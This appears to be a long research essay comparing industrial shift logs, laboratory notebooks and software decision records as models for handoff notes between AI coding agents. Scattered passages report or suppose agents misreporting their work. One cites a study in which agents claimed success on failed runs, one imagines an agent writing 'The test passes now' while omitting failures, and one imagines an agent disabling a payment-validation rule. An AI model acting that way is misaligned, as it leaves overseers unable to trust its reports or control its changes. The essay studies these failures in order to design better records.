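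The account of the explosion is a reconstruction, because little physical evidence survived and none of the platform's senior managers did either. Lord Cullen's public inquiry considered many possible causes and concluded that the most likely was a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate through the unsecured plate, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. A log entry about the valve would have helped the inquiry even if nobody had read it that night. To help the night shift, somebody would have had to read it before starting the pump, and it would have needed to state the consequence as well as the event, as in "Safety valve off the standby pump. Do not start."

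### Buncefield's three pipelines

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the regulators who investigated the accident, describes a different failure. Buncefield was a fuel depot north of London that received petrol and other fuels through three pipelines. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The control-room screen showed the same level while the tank kept filling, so no alarm sounded, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed at 5:37, and the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

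On the night of the Buncefield explosion, two pipelines were delivering large batches of unleaded petrol, and the supervisors were wrong about which pipeline was filling which tank. *The contribution of fatigue and shift-work to the Buncefield explosion* (Wilkinson and Bell, 2015) reports that the mistake had lasted through several handovers. If the supervisors had been right, neither tank would have filled up during that shift, so they were not worried when the alarm did not sound.

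The same two supervisors had been involved since 9 December. With 12-hour shifts, the person who takes over in the evening often hands back to the same colleague the next morning. This is usually an advantage, since both already know the situation, but Wilkinson and Lardner point out that a mistake can then pass back and forth without anyone new to question it. Four handovers before the accident took place at busy times, and one of the supervisors had worked on his own for only six weeks.

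The depot had several records, and each lacked something different.

- **The handover logs.** There were two, which the supervisors had largely made themselves. The pipeline log was designed around the one pipeline that the supervisors controlled from the site. They noted information about the other two, one of which was filling Tank 912, only now and then. They also filled in the form at the end of the shift instead of during it.
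- **The defects log.** The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. None of this was in the log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.
- **The gauge system's own data.** It contained the flat line from 3:05, but the supervisors were waiting for an alarm, and the display for Tank 912 was behind several others on the only screen.

Better logs could not have included the rise in the pipeline's flow from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion, because nobody had told the supervisors about it. But a handover that covered all three pipelines could have exposed their mistake, particularly if they had been required to check the information against the gauges together. They were not. The handover lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and they were not paid for the time.

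The records of the sticking gauge are the clearest example of logs that served neither reader well. Supervisors often freed the gauge themselves, by raising it to the top and letting it settle, or the maintenance contractor fixed it. It was usually working again by the end of the shift, so a supervisor writing for the next shift had little reason to mention it. Wilkinson and Lardner found that supervisors concentrated on what they thought the following shift would need and gave less thought to longer-term needs. Nobody pieced together the failures from the shift logs, the contractor's service reports and the gauge data until investigators did so after the accident, as *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) describes. The Department of Energy's rule that supervisors review logs for trends is meant to catch dangerous patterns in entries that are harmless individually.

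### Do better logs make better handovers?

Most of the advice on plant logs comes from one researcher, Ronny Lardner, who studied handovers at a process plant for a master's thesis in 1992 and reviewed the literature for HSE in 1996. His review divides a shift change into preparation by the outgoing worker, the exchange itself, and cross-checking by the incoming worker. HSE's guidance still uses these three steps. It also advises companies to schedule maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, because most of the accidents it attributes to poor handovers involved planned maintenance.

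Wilkinson and Lardner looked for later research in 2012 and found little. They traced much of the guidance for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and space missions back to Lardner's work, so agreement between these industries is weaker evidence than it appears. They concluded that companies needed to apply the existing advice rather than wait for more studies. Companies were not applying it consistently. HSE had examined handovers at 16 offshore companies and found that some had not defined what information staff needed, gave too little training or written guidance, rarely checked handovers, or had already had accidents involving miscommunication at shift change. HPOG's *Communications*, a 2011 briefing note, lists these findings without saying how many companies each applied to.

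There is less evidence that following the advice works. At the British refinery, Adamson and colleagues replaced the desk diaries with structured logs for about 55 posts, designed with the operators' help. Every log had fields for safety, maintenance and technical problems, outstanding work, remarks and the writers' signatures. Fields for matters such as plant conditions or the environment appeared only where the post needed them. In the pilot area, operators recorded more about maintenance and noted times more consistently. Three months after the change, 71% of the 38 staff interviewed thought that people filled in the logs better, and 66% thought that handovers had improved. These are opinions collected by the people who ran the project, one of whom worked for the refinery's owner. The refinery had also had no accidents caused by poor handovers, so the project could not show a reduction.

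Plocher and colleagues ran a more controlled test at a refinery in Durban. The ASM Consortium, a research group led by the control-systems company Honeywell, paid for it, and several of the researchers worked for Honeywell. Ten pairs of experienced operators worked on a simulator. In each pair, one operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down, kept a log and handed over to the other, who restarted it. Then they swapped roles and dealt with the other emergency. For the first handover they used the refinery's usual log, with general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". For the second they used a log with detailed subheadings, and the writer had to say so if there was nothing to report under one.

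| Measure | Usual log | Structured log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected items that were in the log | 57.5% | 76.1% |
| Items the incoming operator recalled straight after the handover | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Questions the incoming operator answered correctly while restarting the unit | 48.6% | 56.4% |
| Length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

Only the gain in the log was clearly larger than chance would produce. The other measures also improved, but ten pairs are too few to rule out chance. Even with the better log, incoming operators could recall only about half of what experts thought they should know, so they did not remember a good part of what was in the log.

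Two features of the design favoured the structured log. Every pair used it second, after practising one emergency and one handover. The researchers fixed this order because operators who had seen the detailed headings might have remembered them when using the usual log. They thought practice would matter little to people with a median of 20 years in operations, but few of them can have done many handovers on a simulator with researchers scoring them. The researchers also wrote each emergency to include at least one event for every heading in the structured log. On an ordinary night, several headings would have been empty. The researchers suggest that less experienced operators would gain more from the structured log, which is plausible but untested.

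The Durban operators filled in most of the structured log during the shift, so they did not leave the extra writing to the last few busy minutes. This benefit came from keeping a running log and did not depend on the log's headings.

### An agent's record of its actions

An agent's raw record is more like the gauge data at Buncefield than the shift logs there. The harness stores each command and its result as they happen, so the agent can't forget to make an entry. In the payment case, the record would contain the command that turned off the rule against payments without a valid customer, even if the agent never thought of it again. Nobody on Piper Alpha had an automatic record like this for the valve.

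But the harness, unlike a person keeping a log, doesn't choose what is worth writing down, so the command that turned off the rule is one line among thousands of file listings and test results. The record also lacks plans that the agent never wrote out, such as the intention to turn the rule back on after the last copy. It suits an investigator better than a successor. The successors in KC and Budathoki's study coped well with the whole record of a short repair, but a job that lasts weeks would need a shorter one.

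A program could also look for patterns in the record that an agent would miss within a single session. Suppose the connection to the payment database drops once in every session, and each time the agent reconnects and continues. Each agent will treat the drop as a minor problem it has already fixed, just as the supervisors did with the gauge. A few lines of code can count how often the same error appears across all sessions, and the harness could put the count into the next handoff note. With human logs, a supervisor needs time to read the old entries to find such a pattern.

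### A log that produces its own handoff file

The most direct attempt to give agents a running log comes from dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Conversational*. It is for developers who switch between coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Grok. Each of these keeps its own private history, so the next one knows nothing of what the last one agreed with the user. The tool collects their visible conversations in one file and only ever adds to it. It works in these steps:

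1. A small script notices a new message from the user or an agent.
2. The tool locks the log so that two agents can't write at once, then adds the message with its time, author, agent and project folder.
3. An ordinary program, without a language model, rebuilds four shorter files from the log: the current state, the decisions, the tasks, and a handoff file for an agent that knows nothing of the work.
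4. When an agent settles a question, it runs a command that adds the decision to the log, with the reason and the messages it came from. Similar commands open, update and close tasks.
5. A new agent reads the short files first. If it needs more, it asks for part of the log, such as another agent's last 20 messages or those around a particular event.

Nobody edits the short files directly. To change a decision, an agent adds an event to the log, and the program rebuilds the list. Because the program generates the files from the log rather than from their earlier versions, errors should not accumulate as they did along Liu's chains of notes.

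Dos Santos Filho built much more than he tested. The released version has 51 automated tests that check whether the software behaves as designed, but the only trial in use was the development of the tool itself, on one person's computer. On 21 June 2026 the log from that trial contained 570 events, including 304 from Codex, 79 from Claude and 67 from Grok. Most of the others had no agent label. The agents used the log to review one another's work and found a fault in how the tool searched older messages. The trial didn't compare them with agents that used ordinary notes or no notes, so it can't show whether successors did better with the tool.

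Of the 570 events, 562 were messages, which leaves at most eight for decisions and tasks. The agents were designing a whole tool, so it is more likely that they recorded only a few of their decisions than that they had few to make. This is a weakness of the list of decisions, which contains only what agents chose to record, and agents forget things at that step too.

The log also leaves out commands and their results, partly to protect private data. For the payment database, it would contain the company's order about the old tables word for word, if the company gave it in the conversation, but not the command that turned off the rule. A harness's record of actions would fill that gap. The tool also cannot yet rebuild every short file from scratch and check that the result matches, a test that would show whether the log contains everything the files need.

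### Which rules are worth copying

Recording events as they happen carries over best to agents. Harnesses already do this for actions, and it is worth asking the agent to do it for things only it knows. If the agent abandons the application's export function because the function shortens long names, it should note the reason at once, since compaction may remove the evidence from its context window before the session ends. The Buncefield supervisors wrote at the end of the shift and the Durban operators wrote during it, but nobody has compared the two habits in agents.

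The rule against overwriting should apply to the log but not to the handoff note. Chu found summaries that listed an approval as valid after someone had withdrawn it. If the log keeps both the approval and the withdrawal, with their times, a successor can check whether the approval still stands. An agent should rewrite its handoff note freely so that it contains only what is true now, because models often go on using an old entry even when a newer one is available. The European list of outstanding defects works in much the same way, since a repaired defect drops off the list but stays in the log.

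Deriving the summary from the log is a good rule for facts and orders, which a program can copy. A model still has to write anything that needs judgement. In Liu's experiment, access to the full record clearly helped the writer only when the note had to be very short.

A successor needs to know who wrote each entry, because "do not delete the old tables" is an order if it came from the company and only an opinion if it came from a previous session. A label with the author and the time is enough for that. The second signature in a merchant ship's official logbook, the initials in the margin and the mechanic's certificate number exist so that a court or regulator can hold somebody responsible, and a successor has no use for them.

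Dos Santos Filho has put off security features such as hash chains to a later version. In a hash chain, each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so anyone can detect a later change. These features would also mainly help an investigator who suspects tampering. For everyday handoffs, it is more useful to store the log where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete any, so that a careless cleanup command can't erase the only record of what the company asked for.

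## What laboratory notebooks record and what they miss

Unlike a running log, a laboratory notebook should contain enough for someone to repeat the work. Scientists who tried to repeat one another's work have found many gaps in the records. Some gaps are in the notebooks, and others appear only when a scientist turns a notebook into a paper.

### Rules for keeping a notebook

An Oregon State University laboratory guide calls Howard Kanare's *Writing the Laboratory Notebook* (1985) the canonical reference. Kanare, who managed chemical services for a construction-testing company, explained in The Scientist's *Misconduct Case Stresses Importance of Good Notekeeping* that students will need their notes later for classes and perhaps for a dissertation, while industrial scientists need theirs to support patents. The person who uses a student's notes years later is therefore often the same student.

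University guides turn this into a few habits.

- Write down the purpose, in a sentence or two, along with the procedure. Indiana University also wants students to record any change they make to the procedure as they go.
- Record observations as they happen. Gordon College's *Recordkeeping in a lab setting* forbids students to write on loose pages and copy them in later. An entry begins with the time or the step, as in "2:12pm The color of the solution began to darken".
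- Put the summary, with its tables and graphs, at the end of the session, which keeps it apart from the original observations.
- Correct errors as in a ship's deck log, without hiding the original.
- Include enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment, as Caltech's *Notebook* requires.

A chemistry guide from EPFL (2024), a Swiss technical university, is stricter than most about detail. It bans the expression "over night" because this can mean anything from 6 to 16 hours. Yet it lets chemists leave out some conditions. If an entry doesn't mention temperature or atmosphere, the reader should assume room temperature and nitrogen. This saves writing, and colleagues in the same laboratory can still follow the entry, but a chemist elsewhere who normally works in air could follow it exactly and get a different result.

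*Ten Simple Rules for a Computational Biologist's Laboratory Notebook* (Schnell, 2015) adapts these habits for scientists whose experiments run on a computer. Schnell had trouble convincing his own laboratory team that they needed notebooks. He recommends recording the name and version of any program that produces a result, the starting conditions, the parameters and every step from the raw data onwards. Scientists should also keep intermediate results, which can show where an analysis went wrong, and store each version of their code in a system such as git, because a change in the code can drastically change the results. He also recommends recording ideas and meetings, and keeping a table of contents so that others can find things. Schnell presents these rules as best practice and did not test whether they make notebooks easier to use.

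### A laser that nobody built from paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had not got gas lasers to work above about half that pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser and interviewed their members, then visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

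Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". One later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American laboratory set out to build from it, its members still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

The laboratories with working lasers also failed to pass things on because they did not know what mattered. A physicist from the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed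 its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

A better notebook probably would not have solved the first problem, because a physicist who thinks the transformer is unimportant has no reason to write down its inductance. Collins uses the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but have not put into words.

### Pork fat and patience

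In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a second case closely enough to see some of this knowledge being passed on. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals have a very high quality factor, meaning that they ring for a very long time once set vibrating. Western physicists wanted such crystals for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but they measured much lower values until the summer of 1999. That summer, a group in Glasgow succeeded in measuring a high quality factor, after a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov had worked beside them for a week in each of two summers.

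Much of what Checkhov knew was already in print, but readers could easily miss it. A book by the Moscow group contained a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, which a reader might take for a sketch not drawn to scale. The book also recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but words could not convey how much. The Glasgow group learned from Checkhov to do rough runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and above all to be patient. They would have accepted a result after several runs had repeated it, but Checkhov went on making tiny adjustments for days.

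Notebooks helped in two ways. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that some people's skin worked better than others'. They recorded whose grease they had used, in entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". They had earlier spent three weeks trying 20 suspensions on a piece of sapphire Checkhov had left with them, without a good result. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

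Collins describes five kinds of tacit knowledge. He was not writing about agents, so the last column of the table is only an inference from how agents work.

| Kind | In a laboratory | For a successor agent with the raw record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | The scientist keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Available, because the harness stores every command |
| Mismatched salience | Two people attend to different details, so one doesn't explain and the other doesn't ask | Available, but easy to overlook |
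| Ostensive | Showing conveys it and words can't | Rarely a problem, because agents work mostly through text |
| Unrecognised | The scientist does something important without realising it | Available if it was a command, missing if it was a setting on the machine |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they form a sentence | Probably shared if both agents run the same model |

So an agent's record should lose less than a physicist's notebook does, mainly because so little of an agent's work happens outside text.

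### Millikan's unpublished drops

Scientists working with lasers and crystals had often never written down the missing detail. Robert Millikan's notebooks, by contrast, contain measurements that he left out of his paper.

Millikan measured the electric charge on single drops of oil to show that charge comes in whole units. The Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft claimed to have found much smaller charges, so Millikan ran a new set of experiments, as Caltech explains in its introduction to the notebooks. He published the results in August 1913. The paper covered 58 drops, according to Socratic's *How many drops did Millikan measure in the original experiment?* (2014), an answer on a website for students. Millikan wrote that they were "not a selected group" but all the drops from 60 consecutive days. APS's *August, 1913* reports that his notebooks for February to April 1912 contain data on many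 more drops.

Historians disagree about what to make of Millikan's omissions. Holton's *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978) emphasises what the two physicists believed beforehand. Their measurements were very similar, but Millikan was convinced that charge had one smallest unit, and on Holton's reading this conviction helped him decide which drops to trust. Allan Franklin was more concerned with the result. According to Akarinohon's *Robert A. Millikan*, an online encyclopedia article, Franklin concluded that the omissions did not change the value of the charge but made it look more exact. Millikan could give an error of less than half a percent. With all the data it would have been just under 2%, still better than anyone else's. David Goodstein defends Millikan because the paper went on to clarify the remark about 60 days.

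Holton and Franklin could both be right, because a physicist can discard measurements out of conviction and still get close to the right number. Millikan's value was about 0.5% off, and the American Institute of Physics attributes most of that error to a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The viscosity error affected every drop, so publishing the ones he left out would not have removed it.

Historians can argue about this only because Millikan kept the notebooks. An agent's handoff note can mislead in the same way as his paper. Suppose the agent on the payment database makes a change and runs the failing test five times, and it passes three times. If the agent writes only "The test passes now," it leaves out the two failures, and its successor has no reason to look further unless it can read a record of them.

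### Methods missing from cancer papers

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, measured how much detail papers leave out. They set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed 50, from 23 papers.

The replicators could not design any of the 193 experiments from the paper and its supplements alone. They needed few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, moderate ones for 60, and strong or extreme ones for 39. In one of the extreme cases, the paper did not say how many cells the scientists had injected into each mouse or exactly which days they took measurements.

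In many cases the scientists did have this information. One group sent the stock numbers and ages of its mice, details of the injections, a full microscopy protocol, and a further test left out of the paper because the journal limited supplementary figures. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful with 79 of the experiments. For another 61 they gave no help or did not reply, so nobody knows whether their notebooks contained the answers. Some who did reply wrote only that they had used "a standard procedure", which may be all their notebooks recorded.

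Full instructions were often not enough either. Outside experts reviewed each plan before the work began, and the journal invited the original scientists to take part. Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to the plan, and the laboratories could make those changes in full in only 21 of the 51. In one experiment, the mice developed cancer as expected, but the glow meant to show its progress never appeared. The replicating laboratory had to select brighter cells and work out a new timetable.

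Errington and colleagues point out that such a failure may occur because the original result is wrong, because the new laboratory departed from the plan without noticing, or because the result depends on a condition that nobody has identified. The third case would be like the transformer in the laser, but we can't tell from the project how often it happened. The papers are also fairly old, and some journals have since asked for more detail.

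### Notebooks that no longer run

A Jupyter notebook is a file that contains a program, its explanation and its results, so in principle it leaves out much less than a paper. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested this by collecting the notebooks that went with 3,467 biomedical papers and automatically rerunning those written in Python, the most common language.

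| Stage | Notebooks |
| --- | --- |
| Found, in all programming languages | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| The program tried to rerun them | 15,817 |
| The software that they listed installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Even when the listed software installed, only about 12% of the notebooks ran to the end, and 8% gave the same results. Most of the others stopped because the list was incomplete. In 6,588 cases the computer could not find or load a module (a ready-made piece of software) that the code needed. In 1,249 cases the code could not find or read a file, typically because the scientists had not shared the data or the code looked for it in a folder on their own computer.

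The code had presumably worked for the scientists who wrote it, because their computers had the modules and the files. Nothing prompted them to mention either, just as nothing prompts a chemist at EPFL to mention nitrogen. A notebook can keep every step of the analysis and still omit such details.

The test was harsh, because the program stopped where a person might have installed the missing module in a minute. A notebook that doesn't run can also contain a good analysis. But *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* summarises an earlier study of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub that found similar problems: about 24% ran, and 4% gave the same results. One possible reason for the different results is that a scientist can run the parts of a notebook in any order, and the order can affect the output.

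### Failed attempts and puzzling results in agents' logs

Research agents have begun to keep notes like these, as Claude did in Mishra-Sharma's project. But KC and Budathoki did not test whether another agent or a person could repeat finished work from such notes, and neither did Liu.

Agents' own accounts of failure may also be unreliable. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the renamed calendar field, the agents reported success in nearly every run that had failed. An agent can't record a failure it hasn't noticed, so its log should include what the system returned, in this case an event with no participants, as well as the agent's view that the job was done.

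Two rules from the laboratory seem especially worth copying. An agent should record observations that it can't yet explain, and it should record what it tried and what happened. For the payment database, a good entry might read:

> 15:20. Ran the totals test three times with no changes. It failed by 0.03, failed by 0.07, then passed. I don't know why.
> 15:45. Suspected rounding. Rounded each amount to two decimals before adding. Still failed by 0.03. Removed the change.

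The one pass is probably the best clue in the entry, because a rounding error should give the same total every time. A tidier agent might leave it out because it doesn't fit the rounding theory, and successors seldom recover an omitted clue, as Liu's chains showed.

The second part of the entry is more useful than "rounding ruled out". A failed attempt is evidence only about the method tried. The Glasgow group failed for months with a technique that eventually worked, and if they had recorded only that sapphire does not ring for long, a successor might have given up. An agent that writes "rounding ruled out" could likewise stop its successor from rounding at a different step, which might be the right fix. *Ten simple rules for executing an inherited research plan in computational biology*, a 2026 guide for people who take over a project, advises them to treat debugging and negative results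 as information about what they have inherited.

Collins also wants scientists to report how many attempts a result took, for instance 165 runs the first time and about seven for each new sample now, so that others know how long to persist. Scientists tend to leave this out because it looks like weakness. Agents could easily add it, since a harness could count the attempts automatically. A successor that knows a repair took its predecessor 30 tries is less likely to abandon it after three.

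Asking for these entries may not be enough, since a similar request did not help Liu's agents. It is safer for the harness to copy test results into the notebook and leave only the comments to the agent. The handoff note could serve as Schnell's table of contents, with one line for each attempt and a pointer to the full entry, which would keep the notebook usable as it grows.

Samuel and Mietchen's method also suggests a way to find gaps in an agent's notebook. The harness could start an empty machine, give a fresh agent only the notebook, and have it repeat one finished step, such as copying the customer table into a scratch database. If the copy needs a program that the predecessor installed on the first day but never recorded, the attempt will fail immediately, while the predecessor's machine is still available to check. The test would miss conditions that both machines share, such as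 a time zone, just as a colleague at EPFL would not notice that an entry leaves out the nitrogen.

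## Engineering journals, decision records and resuming old work

Every day, programmers stop in the middle of tasks and return to them later, much as students reopen old laboratory notebooks. Both remember doing the work. If they still need time to get back into it, a successor agent that remembers nothing should need at least as much help from the record.

### Programmers returning to their own code

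Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed almost 10,000 sessions that earlier researchers had recorded from 85 programmers in 2005. The programmers' editing software had logged their edits and many of their movements around the code. A session ended after 15 minutes without logged activity. Parnin and Rugaber measured the "edit lag", the time between the start of a session and the first change to the code.

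The programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any edits. In about 30%, it took them more than half an hour.

For 12 of the programmers, who all worked at one site, the log also recorded where they went first. In 7.5% of sessions, they made their first edit without visiting any other method (a named block of code). In another 10% or so, they looked elsewhere and then returned to the method they had last edited. In the remaining 83%, they began editing somewhere else. They typically visited 2 to 12 places before changing anything, with a mean of 7. When they continued with the method they had last edited, they started within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% when they navigated elsewhere first.

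The other 73 programmers seldom looked at records of the work before their first edit. They opened a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of sessions, the list of errors and warnings in 9%, and the history of earlier versions in 4%. When they opened either list, the delay was over half an hour in three quarters of cases. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that these programmers were sorting out time-consuming errors or planning.

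The log doesn't show whether a programmer is resuming a task or thinking about a new one, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as upper limits on the time it takes to resume. It also doesn't record anything outside the editor, such as a note on the desk. The study is good evidence that programmers spend a lot of time looking around before they change anything, but it doesn't show how much of that time better notes would have saved.

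Small cues can help people resume a task. In one experiment that Parnin and Rugaber cite, people took longer to restart when the mouse cursor had been moved away from the last button they had clicked. Such a cue can only remind people of what they already know. A successor agent doesn't remember the earlier work, so the notes it receives have to contain the facts themselves.

### Reminders that programmers leave for themselves

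Parnin and Rugaber, in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, describe several kinds of reminder and why they fail. Many programmers write comments that begin with "TODO", and a tool collects these in a list, but nothing prompts anyone to open the list. Sticky notes are also easy to ignore. Some programmers therefore leave an error in the code on purpose, so that the program won't compile until they deal with it. They can't overlook the error, but they also can't easily work on anything else in the same code until they fix it.

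Programmers also use such errors to track a change that affects many places. Each place that still needs the change produces an error, and a correct edit removes it. A programmer who stops halfway can continue from the remaining errors, although code can compile and still be wrong. Anthropic's list of features marked "failing" works similarly. For the payment database, the predecessor could write a test for each of the five tables before copying any of them. A successor would then see three failing tests and would not have to interpret "two tables done".

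Parnin and Rugaber propose reminders that are triggered by a condition and appear when somebody needs them. These may suit agents well. A handoff note at the start of a long session has some of the weakness of a TODO comment, because the agent may not need it until thousands of lines of output later. The harness could instead show the company's order whenever the agent issues a command that would delete or rename an old table. Blocking the command would be safer for that order, but a reminder would be enough for advice such as "copy the new rows before switching the application over".

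People's own notes also did rather badly against an automatic record. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. A laboratory experiment then compared notes alone with two automatic records of the programmer's activity. One listed pieces of code in the order the programmer had worked on them, and the other summarised the activity by the names of the program's parts. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with notes alone. They did about equally well with both records but strongly preferred the list in time order.

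KC and Budathoki's agents also gained more from the raw record than from notes. But the programmers were resuming their own work, and a few lines of code may have reminded them of a whole plan that a stranger would not have seen in those lines.

### A record of one decision

The automatic records showed what programmers did but not why. Engineers write down the reasons in decision records. Michael Nygard proposed a short format for them in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the website of the software company Cognitect. He was worried about newcomers who find a puzzling decision without knowing the reasons for it. They might blindly accept or reverse it. Accepting it is fine as long as the reasons still hold, but a team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything. Reversing it can damage something that nobody has tested yet.

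Each record has a short title and covers one decision in a page or two, in four fields.

- **Context** describes the situation and the pressures on the team, whether technical, political or social, in neutral language. If the pressures conflict, the record should make this clear.
- **Decision** is the team's response, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- **Status** is "proposed" until the people concerned agree and "accepted" afterwards. If a later record changes or reverses the decision, the team marks the old one "deprecated" or "superseded" and adds a reference to the new one.
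- **Consequences** lists everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks.

The team keeps the records in the same repository as the code, numbers them in order and never reuses a number. A record for the payment database might read:

> Title: 3. Keep the old payment tables until a person approves deletion
>
> Context: We are moving five tables to a new database. Copying can damage amounts or names without changing the number of rows. The auditor wants to compare the two databases after the move. Keeping both takes more storage, and their contents can become different.
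>
> Decision: We will leave all five old tables unchanged until the head of payments approves their deletion in writing.
>
> Status: Accepted by the head of payments, 3 March.
>
> Consequences: We can go back to the old database if the new one fails. We pay for two copies. Before the application switches over, somebody has to copy the rows added since the last copy. Nobody may rename or change columns in the old tables.

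The context is the most useful part for a successor that already has the order. It mentions the auditor, so the successor can ask the head of payments to reconsider once the auditor has finished. The successor still needs a handoff note, because the record doesn't list which tables the predecessor has copied or which test fails.

When an agent writes a decision record, it should mark its own choices as "proposed" in the status field until a person accepts them, or a successor may mistake them for the company's orders. Whoever replaces a decision must also update the old record's status, because a successor that finds only that record would not otherwise know the decision had been replaced. In the experiments on out-of-date notes, models often kept using old entries that weren't marked as old.

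Cognitect had used the format on a few projects for only about three months when it published the post. Six to ten developers had rotated through those projects, and all said they appreciated the background. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company was reporting on its own method and had no projects without records for comparison.

### Why people stop keeping such records

Researchers call this kind of recorded reasoning "design rationale", and they have worked on ways to capture it since at least Conklin and Yakemovic's *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (1991). An engineer who has just made a choice already knows the reasons and has to interrupt her work to write them down, while the person who benefits may join the project years later, after she has left.

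This can't be the whole explanation, because programmers also skip records that would help themselves. Parnin and Rugaber report that in November 2008, 11,206 users of one popular programming tool displayed their task list, but only 22 used the command for adding a subtask. The programmers in DeLine and Parnin's survey wrote plenty of notes, so they probably weren't against writing things down, but they may have disliked the form these records took.

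Shipman and Marshall reach a similar conclusion in *Formality Considered Harmful*, based on their experience of designing interactive systems and working with their users. They attribute many unexpected difficulties to users who were unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit. Users rejected or worked around the parts of a system that required this. Shipman and Marshall don't count abandoned schemes, but their argument fits the subtask figures well.

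The word "unable" matters as much as "unwilling". Someone making a difficult choice may not yet know which considerations will turn out to be important, so a form that requires them comes too early. Liu's agents had the same difficulty with their ledger, which required conclusions they had not reached. Nygard's format requires only a few paragraphs of ordinary prose.

Decision records are less of a burden for agents than for engineers, since a model can write one in seconds and won't resent the interruption. Even so, agents may not write many records unprompted, judging by the log of dos Santos Filho's project. The harness could prompt for a record as soon as an agent abandons an approach or a person answers one of its questions, while the evidence is still in the context window.

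Readers would then bear more of the burden. A hundred records that took no effort to write still take up room in the successor's context window, and a person has to read the ones that need approval. If an agent writes down its reason for a decision days later, after compaction, that reason may be a guess, so a record that quotes the command and its result would be easier to trust.

### Naur's objection to documents

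The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even complete documents could not do this job. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly build a theory of the program rather than produce text. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. It is roughly the understanding that lets programmers respond intelligently when somebody wants the program changed.

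The people who built a program hold its theory, so the program dies when their team breaks up. It may go on running and producing useful results for years, and people discover that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding the theory, because the program text and documents are not enough to convey it.

Naur's best-known example, in *Programming as Theory Building*, is a compiler written by one group. A second, highly motivated group had the full program text and documentation. In several major cases, the second group proposed changes that made no use of facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed them at length. These patches would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted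 the existing structure.

Naur also describes users of another large program who regularly ran into problems because they had misunderstood its documentation. The producer's own programmers could easily resolve them. Similarly, Collins's laser builders learned from a visit or a telephone call what they had not learned from a published article.

The compiler case shows that able people can read good documents and still miss the design, but it doesn't rule out a document that could have conveyed it. The facilities were in the documentation, so a shorter guide that began with them might have helped. The people who judged the proposals bad had also written the compiler, so they had reason to favour their own structure. There was no group without documentation, so the example can't show how much the documents helped.

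### Testing Naur's claim on agents

If Naur is right, a successor with the code and notes will manage small repairs but handle larger changes badly. On the payment database, it might write a new copying script that works, although the predecessor had already built one that handled long names correctly. After twenty sessions, the project might contain six such scripts, each with slightly different rules. No later session would know which to change, and better notes would do little to prevent this.

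By Naur's definition, a program that only agents work on dies at the end of every session, because its team is gone. But a model can read a medium-sized program in minutes and write an account of how its parts fit together. Whether that account amounts to a theory depends partly on whether models understand anything. Naur's test can be applied without settling this, because it depends on what happens when somebody asks for a change. If the model's account lets it make changes that fit the design, the program is alive again in the sense that matters here.

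The account can contain only what the code reveals. A model could work out that the copying script moves rows in batches of a thousand, but not that the predecessor had tried the export function and rejected it, or that an auditor is waiting. Naur's point holds best for this kind of knowledge, but a decision record can convey such knowledge.

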